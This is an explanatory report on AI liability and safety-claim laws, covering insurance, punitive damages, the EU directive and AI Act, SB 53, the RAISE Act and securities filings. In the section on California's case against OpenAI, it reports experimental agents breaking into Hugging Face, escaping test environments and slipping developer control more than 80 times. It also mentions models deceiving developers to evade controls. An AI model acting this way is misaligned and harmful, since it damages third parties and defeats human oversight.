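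The signed replies described earlier would make liability effective in more cases, because they link an answer to a defendant's model. They wouldn't help when weights are stolen, because a thief wouldn't sign the model's replies.

### Higher caps, compulsory insurance and punitive damages

Higher caps would help most with ordinary losses like the hospital group's. Suppose Anthropic raised its cap from $1 million to $40 million for a thousand customers, each with a 0.5% chance a year of a full claim. The extra cover would cost

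0.5% × $39 million = $195,000 per customer

or about a fifth of a $1 million fee. Some hospitals would gladly pay that, while a company that uses Claude to write advertisements would not, which is an argument for offering higher caps as an option. The more serious objection is that the claims may not be independent. If one flaw struck all thousand customers in the same year, the extra bill would be $39 billion. Raising the cap also does nothing for harm that exceeds the developer's assets.

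Compulsory insurance would ensure that some money is available and give an insurer a financial interest in every developer's safety. Critics reply that a law can't make anyone sell the cover. If the required amount is too high, the rule becomes a ban on developing AI, but an amount low enough to be insurable doesn't cover the catastrophes that justified the rule. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries that the lack of cover is already slowing useful AI and proposes government measures to build up the insurance market.

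American nuclear law offers a compromise. Each reactor operator must buy $500 million of private insurance, and all operators must contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is also the limit of the operators' liability. Critics call that limit a subsidy because the public bears the risk of larger losses. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety, but $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of the losses from the $10 trillion pandemic.

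Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, the developer would pay extra for the risk it took:

punitive damages = expected harm that nobody could pay for / chance of the smaller accident

Suppose releasing a model carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic and a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident costing $10 million. The expected harm from the pandemic would be $100 million. If the smaller accident happened, the court would add a $1 billion penalty. When deciding whether to release the model, the developer would then face an expected penalty of $100 million, equal to the expected harm that the pandemic risk imposes on others.

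The calculation is only as reliable as the 1 in 100,000 estimate, and experts disagree about such numbers. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In this example, that limit would keep the award below $100 million, a tenth of what the formula requires. The proposal would also give developers a strong reason to conceal small accidents.

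## Laws that penalise false or unsupported safety statements

A developer can cap its liability to a customer by contract, but the cap doesn't limit its liability to a regulator or to a patient its software injures. Several recent laws and one old one penalise false or unsupported safety claims whatever the contract says. These laws differ in when outsiders can see the evidence.

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Evidence in advance? | Inspection? | Cost afterwards |
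|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due to apply from 9 December | No | Only through a court, once somebody sues | Full compensation for injured people |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, in summaries the developer writes | No routine inspection | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | No routine inspection | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
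| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, technical documentation | Yes, the regulator can test the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | In force since the 1930s | Yes, a prospectus | Not of safety claims, though banks that sell the shares have a reason to check | Investors' losses, fines, and prison for deliberate fraud |

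### Software as a product in Europe

Since the 1980s, Europeans injured by a defective product have been able to claim compensation from its maker without showing that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or a remote server. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the maker, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The developer of the underlying model may also be liable if the model was the defective part. A maker can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, while it still controls the software.

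The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. The hospital group in the earlier example therefore could not use it to recover its $37 million. The injured patients could sue under it in Europe, and the maker could not limit its liability to them by contract.

The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. That is difficult when the maker has all the evidence, so the directive helps in stages:

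1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It must protect trade secrets.
3. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the maker complies but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.
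5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

According to Chambers, the court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it had an obvious malfunction in normal use.

Suppose a patient gets advice from an app to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine, and she suffers €200,000 of harm. She has a screenshot and her hospital records. The court orders the company to disclose the conversation log and its safety tests for the model that generated the advice. The company refuses, perhaps because the tests went badly. It now has to prove that the app was not defective, and the natural evidence would have been the documents it is withholding.

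If, to use invented odds, she has a 20% chance of winning without the documents, her claim costs the company €40,000 on average. If the presumption raises that chance to 80%, the average cost is €160,000. For 30 such patients, the difference is €3.6 million, enough to fund extensive record-keeping.

The incentive is weaker for a company that has not kept records. The disclosure order covers only evidence the company has, so one that routinely deletes its logs after a week could say it has nothing to disclose. It might still lose, because the patient could rely on the complexity of the technology and the company would have little evidence to rebut her claim.

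The company might also argue that the wrong dose was information, not a defect in a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive still excludes mere information. The argument looks weak for an app designed to work out doses, but it could succeed for a general chatbot that someone asked about a dose.

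Each EU country has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. People generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so an injured Austrian may have to claim under the old rules for a while. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December, although a substantially updated older product can count as new.

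The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on a company's fault. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the idea. The main centrist groups in the European Parliament disagree about it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until they settle this, someone whose only loss from an AI agent is financial has to rely on national law or a contract.

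### What developers must publish in California and New York

The directive applies only after somebody is hurt. California's law, SB 53, makes developers put their safety claims on record beforehand. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must:

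- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

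The first duty matters most here because it lets the state enforce a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

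Under SB 53, "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A false claim about how often a model gets medicine doses wrong would normally fall outside the law, however many hospitals it misled.

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check its published claims. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third-party assessors, but the law sets no minimum for their work. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Late amendments also added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

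Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If that version contradicts what a company published, the evidence will still exist when the attorney general asks for it.

New York will soon have nearly the same rules as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law. The New York law has the same revenue threshold, a similar duty to publish and follow a framework, and the same kind of ban on misleading statements. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.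 New York doesn't require outside audits either. But according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. That office may be able to demand more detail.

### California's case against OpenAI

Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet. The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

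In July, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

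California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws against public nuisances and unfair competition when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

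OpenAI has not yet had a chance to contest these allegations in court. Its spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The older law, California's Unfair Competition Law, may lead to larger penalties. It allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, mostly calculated this way, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants.

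The case also shows how hard it is to get evidence afterwards. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. California can ask a judge to order OpenAI to disclose more, but it can't rely on the European rule that presumes a product is defective when a company fails to comply with a disclosure order.

### The EU regulator's right to test a model

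The EU's AI Act deals with this problem by giving the regulator a right to the evidence before anything goes wrong. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, though some open models are exempt. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

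If the documents don't show whether a provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access through the ordinary customer interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Unlike METR, which had to accept it when Anthropic dropped a planned check on its computing power, the Commission could insist on access and fine a company that refused.

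It can also fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The possible amounts are much larger than in California. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter at $17.0 billion. At that rate for a year, the maximum fine would be

3% × 4 × $17.0 billion ≈ $2 billion

The company takes in SB 53's maximum of $1 million in about eight minutes.

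Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. For models with systemic risk, the Code normally requires independent outside evaluations unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code also requires a provider's safety framework to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking each risk, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. A regulator that receives a misleading answer then knows whom to question.

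The AI Act will also require outside assessment of some "high-risk" AI systems, including AI in certain products that already need independent approval. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

The Commission's powers to obtain evidence about general-purpose models are, on paper, the strongest in the table, but it has had them only since August. Using them well requires people who can evaluate a frontier model. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) asks whether Europe's regulators have the resources.

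### What a company tells investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic disclosed in an amended version on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A week later it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Neither version was in effect when filed, so the wording can still change. Liability depends on the text on the day the statement takes effect.

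If that text contains a false statement about an important fact, or leaves out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue. They generally don't have to show that the company lied or that they read the statement, and an honest mistake is no defence for the company. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they took reasonable care.

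Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 and the price falls to $80 when a safety claim turns out to be false. Buyers could claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion, less any part of the fall that the company can trace to other causes. The banks therefore have good reason to question the company's safety staff before the sale. The SEC reviews what the company discloses but doesn't test its models.

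A false blog post can also lead to a securities fraud claim, but the investor has to prove that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused the loss. Someone who isn't an investor can't use either route, even if the false claim was about a risk to their life.

Anthropic's statement about the threshold is partly a forecast, since it rests on models the company expects to build. US law often protects companies whose honest forecasts turn out wrong, but the statutory protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere but mistaken opinion is not a false statement of fact, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis.

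Anthropic's August Risk Report provides a possible example. If a prospectus had said "not yet by a factor of 2" but omitted the private estimate of just under 2, investors could have argued that the omission made the statement misleading, even though it was literally true.

The threat of lawsuits also leads companies to write long lists of general warnings. Mowshowitz thought the original October filing was full of boilerplate, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down the dangers.

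### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Federal law could change much of this. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had several reasons to worry:

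- Evaluators would not need a licence. This would let new ones start work quickly, but a developer could also look for a lenient one, and there would be no licence to take away from an evaluator who did poor work.
- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court is a sensible safeguard against arbitrary bans, but the developer would hold most of the evidence the government needed.
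- The bill would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

If Congress overrode the bans on misleading statements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act without passing an equivalent, developers would be freer to make unsupported safety claims than they are now. The draft would at least let the government act before a catastrophe, which a penalty for misstatement does not. By mid-November the main bill had still not passed, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to Barmann.

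### Do penalties make promises vaguer?

A common objection to penalties for misstatement is that they punish companies for making specific promises. Suppose one developer promises in its safety framework that outside experts will test every model for two weeks before release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both release a model after three days of internal tests, the first has broken its framework and could face a penalty under SB 53, while the second can argue that three days was appropriate. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its promise as vague as the second's.

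There are signs of this. OpenAI could defend itself against the Midas Project partly because its framework was ambiguous, and the dispute over "insiders" in Anthropic's security policy also depended on unclear wording. Anthropic weakened its commitments on future security in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence because the company gave a different reason.

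SB 53 does not stop a company from making vague safety promises from the start. But the company can't weaken its promises unnoticed, because it must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. Vagueness is also not a complete defence, since the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones. The good-faith exemption protects a company that makes a specific claim that turns out to be an honest mistake.

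The better reply is that some laws don't depend on what the company promised. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court asks whether the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so a vague framework would not help the maker of the dosing app. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined just for giving the regulator an incomplete answer. The objection is strong against SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand, but much weaker against laws that make companies produce evidence or pay for harm.

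States could also require more specific promises. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. If every framework had to name its tests, their pass marks and the people who run the tests, the second developer would find it much harder to call three days appropriate.
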